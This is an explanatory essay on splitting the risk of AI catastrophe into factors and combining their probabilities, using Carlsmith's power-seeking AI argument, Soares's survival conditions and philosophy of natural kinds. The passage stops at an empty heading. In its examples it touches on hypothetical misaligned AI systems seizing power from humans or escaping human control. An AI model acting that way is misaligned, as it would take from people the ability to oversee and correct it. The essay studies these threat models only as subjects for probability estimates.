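# Dividing AI risk into factors: when a division is natural or useful, and how it changes the estimated risk

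## What it means to divide a risk into factors

Dividing a risk into factors means replacing one hard question, "how likely is this harm?", with several smaller questions whose answers combine to answer it. Engineers do this for bridges, and disaster planners do it for volcanoes. People who worry about artificial intelligence do it for the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. The probability of that outcome is informally called P(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) mocks it as a number people make up when they find it vexing to keep all the considerations in their heads. Dividing the risk into factors is a way to keep track of those considerations.

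*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the risk that AI systems with the wrong goals permanently seize power from humans into six conditions, all of which would have to be true by 2070. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six gave about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Nate Soares, posting as So8res, 2022) considers much the same risk but lists things that have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, a leading AI organisation needs enough time, researchers need to see every lethal problem well in advance, and the team that builds the system must not leak it. Soares argues that a single failure can be enough for ruin, and he put the probability of ruin above 90%.

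Most of that gap probably comes from what the two men believe about AI. Soares calls his list a toy model and grants that its items are correlated. But how the risk is divided also matters. In an invented example, someone with no firm views lists six steps that a disaster requires and gives each a generous-sounding 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 12%. The same person then lists six separate ways the disaster could happen and gives each a modest-sounding 10% chance. If the six are independent, the risk is about 47%. The two estimates differ this much even though every input seems reasonable. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster that needs every condition on a list is at most as probable as any one of them, while a disaster that any condition can cause is at least as probable as each.

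### The basic terms

Suppose an electricity company wants to know how likely it is that AI will cause a week-long blackout in its region within five years.

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) points out that risk has no single definition. The European Union's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In 1983 the Royal Society defined it as the probability that a particular adverse event occurs in a stated period. The company's question already fixes the severity (a week, the whole region), as do most arguments about AI catastrophe, so only the probability, as the Royal Society defined it, is left to estimate.

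The harm is the bad outcome, here the blackout. A factor is one of the parts into which someone divides the risk of that harm. A step is a factor that must occur, together with the other steps, for the harm to happen. For an attack to cause a week-long blackout, the attacker must obtain an AI model that is good at hacking, break into the grid's control system, and do damage that engineers cannot repair in a few days. A pathway is a factor that could bring about the harm without the other pathways. A hostile attack is one pathway, and a blunder by an AI system that the company uses to balance supply is another, since it needs no attacker.

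Whether something counts as a step or a pathway depends on the outcome you are considering. Soares's requirements are steps towards survival, so failing any one of them is a pathway to ruin. Carlsmith's six premises are steps towards catastrophe, and his appendix restates them as six chances for things to turn out fine, any one of which would be enough. One philosophical argument about AI uses four such pathways to survival.

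Pathways can overlap, because the company might suffer both an attack and a blunder in the same five years. Suppose the probability of a blackout from an attack is 3%, from a blunder 2%, and of both 0.5%. The probability of at least one is then 4.5%, not 5%, because adding 3% and 2% counts the overlap twice. A partition avoids this double counting by dividing the possibilities into cases that do not overlap and together cover everything: an attack without a blunder, a blunder without an attack, both, only some other AI cause, and no AI-caused blackout. The fourth case is a catch-all for causes nobody thought of. If the company gives it a probability of 1%, the combined risk, meaning the probability that the harm happens by any route, is 5.5%. Refinement splits one case into smaller ones, such as attacks that a government ordered and attacks that no government ordered.

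Published work on AI contains the same parts. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six of his premises. This catch-all is narrow, since it still omits catastrophes in which AI simply empowers the wrong people. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a partition that Sean Herrington and a group at the 2026 AI Safety Camp built out of yes-or-no questions. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely? If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI? Does that AI have an internal model of the danger it is causing, and does it expect the danger to occur? Each question refines a case left by the previous one, and the partition covers every case because every question has a "no" branch.

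### Conditional probability

The probability of a step usually depends on what has already happened. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Carlsmith gave 65% to the premise that a certain kind of AI will become feasible by 2070: systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them. He gave 80% to there being strong incentives to build such systems, supposing they are feasible. Picture a hundred equally likely futures. The systems are feasible in 65 of them, and strong incentives exist in 80% of those 65, which is 52. The probability of both is therefore 52%. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

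P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Nothing in this rule requires the steps to be independent of one another. The conditioning takes care of the connection between them.

A premise's probability can depend a good deal on what is supposed. Carlsmith's next premise is, roughly, that safe versions of these systems will be much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive to deploy. He gave it 40%, supposing that the systems are feasible and the incentives strong. In a shorter version of the argument, which drops the premise about incentives, he gave nearly the same claim only 35%, reasoning that fewer unsafe systems would look attractive without strong incentives. With an 80% chance of strong incentives, the two figures are consistent if the claim has a probability of about 15% when incentives are weak: 80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%.

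It is easy to put an unconditional probability into a chain by mistake. Suppose the earlier steps together have a probability of 10%, and the last step has a 40% chance if they happen and no chance otherwise. The whole chain and the last step by itself then both have a probability of 4%. An assessor who multiplies 10% by that 4% gets 0.4%, which counts the doubt about the earlier steps twice. Carlsmith worried about a subtler form of this mistake, in which people fail to imagine what they would believe if they had really learned that the earlier premises were true.

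### Steps, pathways and components

Dividing a risk into steps shows what would all have to happen for the harm to occur, and so where someone might interrupt it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces several catastrophic risks step by step. For weapons of mass destruction, a model has dangerous capabilities, a chemical, biological or similar agent is released, and mass injury and death follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sketches a longer chain: real-world effects occur, they spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and humanity fails to recover. The paper insists on a separate argument for each step. For example, evidence that AI could badly disrupt the world economy does little to show that the survivors could never rebuild.

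A list of pathways gives the ways a risk could come about, which is different from dividing it into factors. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two pathways: people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki use four: misaligned autonomous systems, harmful use by humans, failures inside organisations, and competitive pressure to deploy. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify scenarios in which all or almost all humans are killed. Chin reviewed many such overviews, some with two categories and some with six, and found the choice of categories "fairly subjective".

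Components come from the study of natural disasters, where analysts split risk into hazard (the source of potential harm), exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would harm them). For a volcano, these are the eruption, the people and buildings near it, and the lack of shelters or an evacuation plan. Analysts use this division to identify what makes the risk as large as it is, which points to a kind of remedy. For example, a government can't stop an eruption, but it can limit exposure by refusing building permits on the slopes.

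Zanotti and colleagues apply the scheme to AI. A system that misses skin cancers is worrying because of the hazard. A recommender system, which picks the videos and advertisements people see online, does little damage to most individuals, but virtually every user of a platform is exposed to it. A social robot in a home for older adults is a mild hazard and reaches few people, so the concern is how vulnerable those people are. The remedy depends on the factor. Banning a product, as several countries did with asbestos, removes the hazard; age limits on social networks reduce exposure; spam filters make users less vulnerable.

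Components are like steps in that there is no risk unless all three are present. But they do not follow one another in time, and exposure is often a count of people rather than a probability, so multiplying three percentages would usually make no sense.

Real assessments mix these forms. The EA Forum entry gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together, or if a third condition holds without them. If there is a 20% chance that the first two both hold, and the third holds in 10% of the remaining cases, the total risk is 28%.

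### Changing the event and changing the estimate

When two people divide a risk differently and report different totals, they may be assessing different events. P(doom) is especially prone to this. Axios notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting as existential any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which includes worlds where billions of people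 live on without power. His revised figure is also "more than 10%", but it is for a loss of power by 2070 rather than everyone dying within ten years.

The same beliefs can also produce different estimates, depending on which outcomes the question covers. Suppose an assessor gives 4% to extinction, 9% to permanent disempowerment with survivors, and 2% to an irreversible collapse that involves neither. This person would answer 4% if asked about extinction and 15% if asked about existential catastrophe in the wide sense, which includes all three outcomes.

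Herrington's map keeps this kind of change separate from the division. The danger and the timeframe are labels outside the tree, so a user who replaces "everyone dies" with "a bioweapon gets deployed" can see that the subject has changed. In other cases the event becomes narrower without anyone noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that do not, such as a slow, irreversible handover of decisions to machines. If the catastrophe has a probability of 10%, and 20% of such catastrophes end in an existential outcome, that branch contributes 2%. If the slow handover contributes another 3%, the combined risk is 5%. An assessor who stops after the first branch would estimate only 2%, in effect assuming that the second contributes nothing.

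If the event and the evidence stay fixed, a coherent assessor, meaning one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, should give the same total however the risk is divided. In his appendix, Carlsmith gets a risk of about 5% with either six premises or three, and about a 95% chance of safety when the premises are written as chances of avoiding the disaster. He made these numbers consistent on purpose, so they are weak evidence of what a new reader would estimate from the three-premise version alone. A coherent assessor's total can also change for a good reason, when dividing the risk brings something new to mind. While splitting cases, Herrington's group noticed that they had been assuming dangerous AIs would want to cause harm, and came to think it considerably more likely that a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI would cause a disaster by mistake.

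Carlsmith suspected that people are generally reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the product even if it adds no real obstacle. He also saw a danger in using very few premises, which can hide how much has to be true.

A division of a risk is natural if it follows real differences in causes or properties, so that knowing which category a case belongs to supports further predictions about it. A division is useful if it helps someone estimate the risk, communicate it or act on it, whether or not it is natural. For example, the line between natural and technological disasters seems useful but not very natural. Zanotti and colleagues note that it is practical in many settings, yet the same risk can fall on either side of it depending on the situation. The map of the doom debate drew complaints of both sorts. One commenter thought misaligned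 superintelligence and specialised AI systems were different categories that needed separate treatment. Another saw no forecasting value in asking whether an AI knows that catastrophe is possible, and would rather have asked whether governments will agree on a strong treaty banning the technology.

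## What the probability rules fix and what they leave to judgement

Two rules guarantee that a coherent assessor gets the same combined risk from every correct division of it. The chain rule multiplies steps, each conditional on those before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

When cases cannot happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives this addition rule as one of the three axioms of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's elementary theory of probability.

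Take the electricity company's 3% chance of a week-long blackout from an attack. Suppose the figure came from three steps: a 30% chance that someone uses AI to attack the grid within five years, a 25% chance that the attacker then breaks into the control system, and a 40% chance that the damage then lasts a week. An analyst objects that governments are far more capable than other attackers, and refines the estimate by asking whether a government ordered the attack. In 1,000 equally likely futures, the company might expect these numbers:

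| | Attacks | Break-ins | Week-long blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government ordered it | 100 | 45 | 27 |
| No government ordered it | 200 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 300 | 75 | 30 |

The top row gives 10% × 45% × 60% = 2.7%, and the row below it gives 20% × 15% × 10% = 0.3%. They add up to the original 3%. The company now knows that nine tenths of this risk comes from governments, but the total risk has not changed.

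Any refinement works this way, since the probabilities of the smaller cases must add up to the probability of the case they replace. Two partitions that cut across each other also give the same total. If one analyst sorts blackouts by attacker and another by season, combining their lists gives cases such as "a government attack in winter", and both totals are sums over these cases.

The conditional probabilities need the right weights. The 40% chance of lasting damage is an average of 60% for governments and 10% for everyone else, weighted by their shares of the break-ins (45 and 30 of the 75). Someone who takes the plain average, 35%, will get a risk of 2.6% and may think the refinement lowered it.

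The chain rule also works in any order. The company could start from the probability of a week-long blackout and ask how often an AI-assisted break-in would be the cause. That is correct but probably not much help, because the company would usually work out the first number from the second. The philosopher Climenhaga says that some probabilities are basic and others get their values from them, as weight depends on mass and gravity.

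The two rules also give the total for Sienicki and Sienicki's two kinds of existential outcome, those with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those without:

existential risk = p × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome and no catastrophe)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe. Q is the probability, given the catastrophe, of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The authors put no numbers into the formula, and it does not assume independence. The two branches cannot overlap, though their causes can interact.

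The total risk does not depend on where the assessor draws the line around "catastrophe". In the earlier example, a 10% chance of catastrophe contributed 2% and the other branch 3%, for a total of 5%. A looser definition might raise p to 20%, with 15% of the catastrophes it covers ending in an existential outcome. The catastrophe branch then contributes 3%, and the other branch must fall to 2% because one percentage point of risk has moved out of it.

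A single factor can still mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a safeguard may prevent mostly the catastrophes that humanity would have recovered from, so that a larger share of the remaining ones are unrecoverable. Under the stricter definition, recoverable catastrophes have a probability of 8% and unrecoverable ones 2%. If a safeguard cuts these to 3% and 1.5%, the chance that a catastrophe is existential rises from 20% to 33%, while the combined risk falls from 5% to 4.5%.

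### Overlapping pathways

Adding overlapping pathways counts the overlap twice, as with the company's attack and blunder, so the assessor has to subtract it once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For three pathways, you add the three probabilities, subtract the overlap of each pair, and add back the overlap of all three, because the subtraction removed it one time too many. This method, called inclusion-exclusion, works for any number of pathways, but ten pathways require 1,023 probabilities, which is too many to estimate one by one.

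If the overlap is unknown, the separate probabilities still limit the combined risk. Suppose two pathways have probabilities of 30% and 40%. If they never happen together, the chance of at least one is 70%. If the 30% pathway happens only when the other does, the chance of at least one is 40%. If the pathways are independent, the chance of both is 12% and the chance of at least one is 58%. In general, the combined risk is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of the probabilities, or 100% if the sum exceeds that.

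These limits can be far apart. The six 10% pathways in the introductory example gave 47% because we assumed they were independent. Without that assumption, the total could be anything from 10% to 60%. Steps have the same problem if their probabilities are not conditional on the earlier steps. Six steps with a 70% chance each give 12% if they are independent, up to 70% if they tend to happen together, and possibly zero if some make others less likely.

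The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, explains why assuming independence needs its own justification, even when no one has shown a dependence. If 40% of a population smokes and 10% has lung cancer, independence implies that 4% are smokers with lung cancer. The true figure could be higher or lower, and the two percentages don't determine which. Van Fraassen also describes how Daniel Bernoulli, in the 1730s, calculated the chance that all six known planets would orbit within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator. Bernoulli gave each planet a probability of 1/12 and multiplied, which assumed that nothing linked the planets. That assumption made the result tiny, about 3 in 10 million, and he concluded that the arrangement was not due to chance.

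AI pathways often have causes in common. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition may weaken safeguards and that failures inside organisations may give AI systems more access. Their three existential outcomes can also overlap. Suppose that, given a catastrophe, the chance of extinction is 10%, of irreversible collapse 15%, and of permanent disempowerment 20%. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 90% × 85% × 80% = 61%, so the chance of at least one is 39%. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 20% or as high as 45%.

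An assessor can avoid the overlap by estimating each pathway in turn, counting only the futures where the earlier ones have not happened. The company estimated 3% for a blackout from an attack, 2% for one from a blunder and 0.5% for both. A blunder therefore causes a blackout without an attack also causing one in 1.5% of all futures. Given the 97% of futures with no blackout from an attack, the conditional probability of one from a blunder is about 1.55%, and the total is 3% + 97% × 1.55% = 4.5%. This works for any list of pathways, provided that the assessor actually imagines the earlier ones not happening and adjusts the number.

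### Small errors, repeated

An assessor can handle the overlaps perfectly and still go wrong by making the same small error many times. Imagine someone who feels that no pathway deserves less than 2%, since stranger things have happened. With ten independent pathways, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

and with fifty it is 64%. If each pathway really had a probability of 0.1%, the correct answers would be about 1% and 5%. Nearly all of the estimated risk would come from the 2% minimum.

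Splitting pathways more finely makes this worse. If someone splits a 2% pathway into ten variants that cannot overlap, the variants' probabilities should still add up to 2%, but giving each one the 2% minimum raises the total to 20%.

With steps, the equivalent mistake is reluctance to assign high enough probabilities. Six steps that each truly have a 90% chance, given the earlier ones, have a 53% chance of all happening. An assessor who puts each at 80% gets 26%. Each estimate is only a ninth too low, but together the six errors halve the answer. More steps require more precision. For twenty equally likely steps to have the same 53% chance of all happening, each must have a probability of about 97%, given the earlier ones, and an assessor who stops at 90% gets 12%. This mistake is part of the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching a low probability by multiplying the probabilities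 of many steps.

Whether the mistake raises or lowers the estimated risk depends on what the steps lead to. If all six are needed for a disaster, giving each step a probability of 80% instead of 90% lowers the risk from 53% to 26%. If all six are needed for survival, the same change raises the risk of disaster from 47% to 74%. So two people who make the same mistake could end up on opposite sides of the debate about AI if one lists what a catastrophe requires and the other lists what safety requires.

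Errors that go in both directions distort the result much less than errors that all go in the same direction. If the assessor puts three of the steps at 80% and three at 100%, the result is 51%, close to the correct 53%.

### Equal shares

An assessor who has no idea how likely the factors are can't get their probabilities from Kolmogorov's axioms alone. The axioms set the probability of a certainty at 1 and of an impossibility at 0, and otherwise only relate probabilities to one another. An old solution is the principle of indifference, which gives cases equal probability when nothing is known that favours one over another. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned this way in 1814. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he was critical of it. The principle works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three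 doors and you know nothing else, your chance of picking the right door is one in three.

The principle can give different answers when there is more than one way to list the cases. Suppose the company knows that someone attacked the grid but has no idea who. If its list is "a government" and "anyone else", the principle gives a government a probability of 1/2. If the list is "a government", "a criminal gang" and "anyone else", the probability is 1/3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability theorist Terrence Fine argued more generally that if we are ignorant about some alternatives, we are also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, but equal shares over each of these give different probabilities.

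Measured quantities have the same problem. Van Fraassen discusses an example from Johannes von Kries. Suppose one unit of mass of a liquid has a volume between 1 and 3, and you want the probability that the volume is below 2. Spreading the probability evenly over volume gives 1/2. But you could equally well describe the liquid by its density, which is mass divided by volume and so lies between 1/3 and 1. The volume is below 2 exactly when the density is above 1/2, and those densities make up three quarters of the range, so spreading the probability evenly over density gives 3/4.

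Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The chance that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether you spread the probability evenly over edge length, face area or volume. *Typical Worlds* (2019) adds that which choice seems natural often just depends on what you are interested in. Similarly, a forecaster who gives equal probability to each year in which an AI capability might arrive will disagree with one who gives equal probability to each possible speed of progress.

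Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are exactly two strategies for resolving such a paradox. The Distinction strategy is to treat the puzzle as several questions that share a wording. The Well-posing strategy is to treat it as one question and look for the single correct way to spread the probability.

Van Fraassen thinks splitting the puzzle into several questions gives up the principle. The principle's whole purpose was to supply probabilities when information is missing, so it isn't much use if someone must first say which quantity is evenly distributed.

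The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to find the single correct answer using symmetry. If two versions of a problem differ only in something irrelevant, such as the unit of measurement, they should have the same probabilities. For quantities that are always positive, this leads to spreading probability evenly over the logarithm. This works for the cubes as long as the range excludes zero. The chance that an edge is under 2 cm, given that it is between 1 and 3 cm, is 63% whether you start from length or from area.

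But the rule fails for a glass that holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. Applying it to water's share of the total gives a 27% chance that at least 5 cc is water, while applying it to the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Jaynes himself accepted that this problem remained ambiguous.

In physics, too, giving equal probability to different lists of cases yields three different statistical laws for particles. One holds for photons, another for electrons, and the third for no known particles. No one could have used the principle of indifference to predict which law would hold for which particles.

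Michael Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes assigning equal probabilities to the possibilities that explain the others. Suppose someone draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, and switches a lamp on only if it is red. Huemer gives the lamp a 1/3 chance of being on, because the marble's colour determines the state of the lamp. Treating "on" and "off" as equally likely would give 1/2 instead. His rule also settles a puzzle about a car that covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. The speed explains the time, so the probability is spread evenly over speeds. This gives a 2/3 chance that the trip takes less than an hour and a half, whereas spreading the probability evenly over times would give 1/2.

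This is a sensible rule for risk, where the factors are usually meant to be causes, but Huemer admits that it doesn't settle every case. Smithson gives an example in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. Huemer assigns 1/3 each to three views of the laws of nature: that they are deterministic, that they are probabilistic, and that they merely summarise what happens. Someone could just as well start with two options, laws that govern events and laws that only summarise them, and then split the governing kind in two. That gives 1/2 to the summary view and 1/4 to each of the others. Both lists are at the same explanatory level, so Huemer's rule gives no reason to prefer either.

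Smithson then tries adding a requirement on Huemer's behalf, that equal shares be used only if each case contains the same number of the most specific possibilities. This gives the right results for playing cards, allowing an equal split between the four suits but not between "the three of clubs" and "any other card". It doesn't help with the laws of nature, because the different kinds of law don't vary along any common scale. The same is probably true of AI pathways. It is hard to see what we would count to compare the ways a company might lose control of an AI system with the ways a government might misuse one.

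Writing a particular partition into the principle doesn't help either. Builes did this for a version that applies to people who are unsure where they are in the world. *Against Self-Location* (2024) replies that specifying a partition is an advantage only if there is some reason to think it is the right one. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains that measure theory, on which modern probability rests, also provides no way to distinguish valid uses of the principle from invalid ones. The book instead uses inductive logic to state the principle precisely.

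When nothing is known, some critics would assign a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, instead of a single number. This avoids making up information, but a range that wide doesn't help anyone make a decision.

Giving AI risks equal shares of probability is suspect unless there is positive evidence that the cases are alike, as there is for the six faces of a die. Authors separate the entries in a list of AI risks for convenience, and published overviews range from two categories to six. If a list had one category for accidents and five for kinds of misuse, equal shares would make misuse five times as likely as an accident, just because someone described misuse in more detail.

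### Missing pathways and missing escapes

Leaving a pathway off the list makes the estimate too low. If the company considers only attacks and blunders, it gets 4.5% instead of 5.5%.

Leaving out a way to avoid the disaster makes the estimate too high. If the company forgets that engineers might repair the damage within a few days, it will assume every break-in causes a week-long blackout and estimate the risk from attacks at 7.5% instead of 3%. Overlooking a safeguard has the same effect. If three independent safeguards each have a 30% chance of preventing a disaster, the chance that all three fail is 34%. Including a fourth independent safeguard of the same quality would lower it to 24%. A real estimate may well omit both dangers and ways to avoid them, and then it is not obvious whether it is too high or too low.

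Adding a catch-all makes any list of pathways logically complete. The second branch in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula is a catch-all, since it covers every existential outcome that comes without the catastrophe. But someone still has to estimate the catch-all's probability, and the usual methods don't work well. For example, an engineer can test a control system only for weaknesses that someone has thought of.

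It is also unclear how new evidence should change the number. As Smithson notes, a catch-all combines many hypotheses, possibly infinitely many, and these may predict different evidence. Suppose the company finds altered control software after a brief power cut. It can ask how likely that would be after an attack or a blunder by its own AI, but it has no good way to say how likely it would be if the cause were not on the list.

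*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that a central difficulty with advanced AI is that nobody can list all the harms it might cause. In medicine, by contrast, doctors know what liver damage looks like, so the open question about a new drug is mostly how often it causes that damage. The paper argues that probabilities require events that people can describe and tell apart, and that without a definite set of outcomes probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning.

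This seems a little too strong. "A blackout caused by AI in some way that is not on our list" is a definite enough event, and in five years the company could probably say whether it had happened. But the company lacks a good reason to choose 1% over 0.1% or 5%.

They propose making the unknown part smaller. They divide catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating this process would move more events out of the unimagined group. There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where a federal programme required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Such a process can't show that the list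 of catastrophes is complete, but it gives assessors more to work with than past disasters alone.

Adding every new scenario to the old total would be a mistake. Suppose the electricity company realises that AI trading programs could disrupt the power market badly enough to cause a blackout, and puts the chance at 0.4%. If the 1% catch-all was meant to cover surprises like this one, it should now fall to 0.6%, and the combined risk should stay at 5.5%. Leaving the catch-all at 1% raises the total to 5.9%, which could still be reasonable if the company found the new pathway so easily that it now thinks it had underestimated how many others there are.

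The company could also estimate the catch-all by subtraction. If it had good reason to believe that the combined risk was 6%, and the listed pathways came to 4.5%, the catch-all would be the remaining 1.5%. But this requires a trustworthy estimate of the combined risk, and people usually divide a risk because they don't have one.

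## What makes a division natural

The rules of probability apply to any partition, sensible or not. An analyst could divide AI catastrophes into those that begin on a Tuesday and those that begin on any other day, and the total would be right, but nobody organises research that way. People do organise research around the more familiar division between misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. That division isn't a partition, since a catastrophe could involve both or neither.

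*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a similar example. One could divide the harm from AI-generated disinformation into the harm from Monday's disinformation, the harm from Tuesday's, and so on. Bales calls this division "neither natural nor useful". Philosophers since Plato have tried to explain such judgments, but the paper's argument requires only the judgment itself.

### Joints and clusters

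In Plato's *Phaedrus* (1914 translation), Socrates recommends dividing things "where the natural joints are" and not hacking through a part like a bad carver. His example is two speeches about love that started from the idea of madness. One condemned a harmful kind of love that falls under madness, and the other praised a divine kind with the same name. Someone who failed to separate the two kinds would have to judge both the same way.

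The metaphor doesn't explain what a joint is, and the philosopher David Lewis (1983) shows why that is hard to do in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. Lewis uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous, so there is a property for every possible way of sorting the world: "Properties carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well." Any two things, however different, have infinitely many properties in common. Lewis therefore singles out as natural the small minority of properties that make things resemble one another and that bear on what things can cause. Belonging to Fred doesn't qualify, and neither does the property of being either golden or wooden. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being metallic is fairly natural because it is based on a group of closely related, more basic properties. Beginning on a Tuesday is about as natural as belonging to Fred, since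 catastrophes that start on the same day need not resemble one another in any other way.

Nelson Goodman's 1950s puzzle about the word "grue" shows how unnatural categories can spoil a prediction. A thing is grue if it is green and is examined before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and is not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The green pattern suggests that emeralds first examined tomorrow will be green, but the grue pattern suggests that they will be blue.

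We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words we start with. Someone might grow up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers blue things examined before midnight and green things not examined by then. That person would define "green" as "grue if examined before midnight, otherwise bleen".

We can easily build a category like this for AI by calling an incident a "misdent" if it happens before 2027 and someone intended the harm, or if it happens later and nobody did. Every misdent so far has had a culprit. But if a government hired detectives to find the culprits behind the misdents of 2027, they would find none, because by definition nobody intended the harm in those incidents.

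Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, the idea that "green" is a better word for predictions because people have often used it for predictions before. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) notes that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to this answer. Entrenchment makes the difference depend on human habits, whereas Lewis wanted an objective difference between the properties themselves. It probably doesn't help much with AI catastrophes, because no way of classifying them has a long record of successful predictions.

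The philosopher Richard Boyd (1991) defends an account that suits messier subjects, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Robins share a song, plumage and a way of nesting because they interbreed and have common ancestors. A robin that cannot sing is still a robin, so no single property is essential. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) say in *Scientific kinds* that this account is becoming the received view among philosophers of science, but they object that it neglects many kinds.

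The philosopher Ian Hacking doubted that property clusters and social kinds count as natural kinds. His doubt applies to misuse, because misuse depends partly on what people intend and what their society permits. But a category can support the predictions a risk analyst wants without being a natural kind like gold or electrons.

A first test of a division, then, is whether knowing a case's category tells you anything about it that isn't already in the definition. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* restates Boyd's idea in terms of information theory, which suggests a way to measure this. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents of misuse and 60 of misalignment. Blocking one user's account would have stopped 36 of the misuse incidents and 6 of the others. For an incident chosen at random, the chance that blocking an account would have worked is 42%. Once you know the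 category, the chance is either 90% or 10%. Information theory measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question in bits, using the formula

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "yes". Knowing the category cuts the uncertainty from 0.98 bits to 0.47. Knowing the day of the week would presumably leave it at about 0.98.

### Rooms, safes and toasters

Herbert Simon, in *The architecture of complexity*, looks instead at how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. He imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. He sets the coefficient for heat flow between neighbouring cubicles at 100 inside a room and 1 or 2 across a room wall. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours, those in the same room have nearly the same temperature,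 but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. For example, a room responds to the average temperature next door, not to the temperature of each cubicle there.

A second test, then, is whether interactions within a factor are stronger than interactions between factors. The result can depend on the timescale, since the rooms are nearly separate over an afternoon but not over a week. There can also be exceptions. Simon notes that most prices in an economy depend closely on only a few others, but consumption has strong links to most of the system.

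A third test is whether someone can change one factor without changing the others. Philosophers call a causal system modular if its mechanisms are independent in this way. Such independence can make a hard problem much easier. In Simon's example, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations at random needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can work on one dial at a time and needs about 500 attempts.

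Nancy Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, describes a simple kind of modular system with equations like these:

x₁ = u₁

x₂ = a x₁ + u₂

Here x₁ might be the number of people who try to misuse an AI model and x₂ the number of successful attacks. Each has its own cause, u₁ or u₂, and these causes can vary independently. To find out how much x₁ affects x₂, an experimenter changes u₁, leaves u₂ alone and observes x₂.

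Cartwright argues that many causal systems are not like this. In a toaster, a lever moves the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster works as it should. Yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. She also imagines a device inside a sealed vacuum, where nobody can reach one part of it without disturbing the whole device. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accept that Cartwright exposed gaps in their earlier argument, but they are not persuaded by some of her criticisms.

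A risk analyst does not need to settle whether causation requires modularity. Being able to change one factor alone is good evidence that the factors are separate. Factors that nobody can change separately may still be real, as the lever and the rack are, but any plan to deal with one has to account for the others.

The same goes for measuring what a policy achieved. Suppose a licensing rule prevents ten attacks with AI and reduces total losses by £30 million. If £12 million of that saving came from accidents the rule also prevented, the average cost of an attack is £1.8 million, not the £3 million we would get by dividing the whole saving by ten. Cartwright points out that the experimenter needs to know the size of the other effects in any case, and that assuming they are zero is also an assumption.

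### Testing misuse and misalignment

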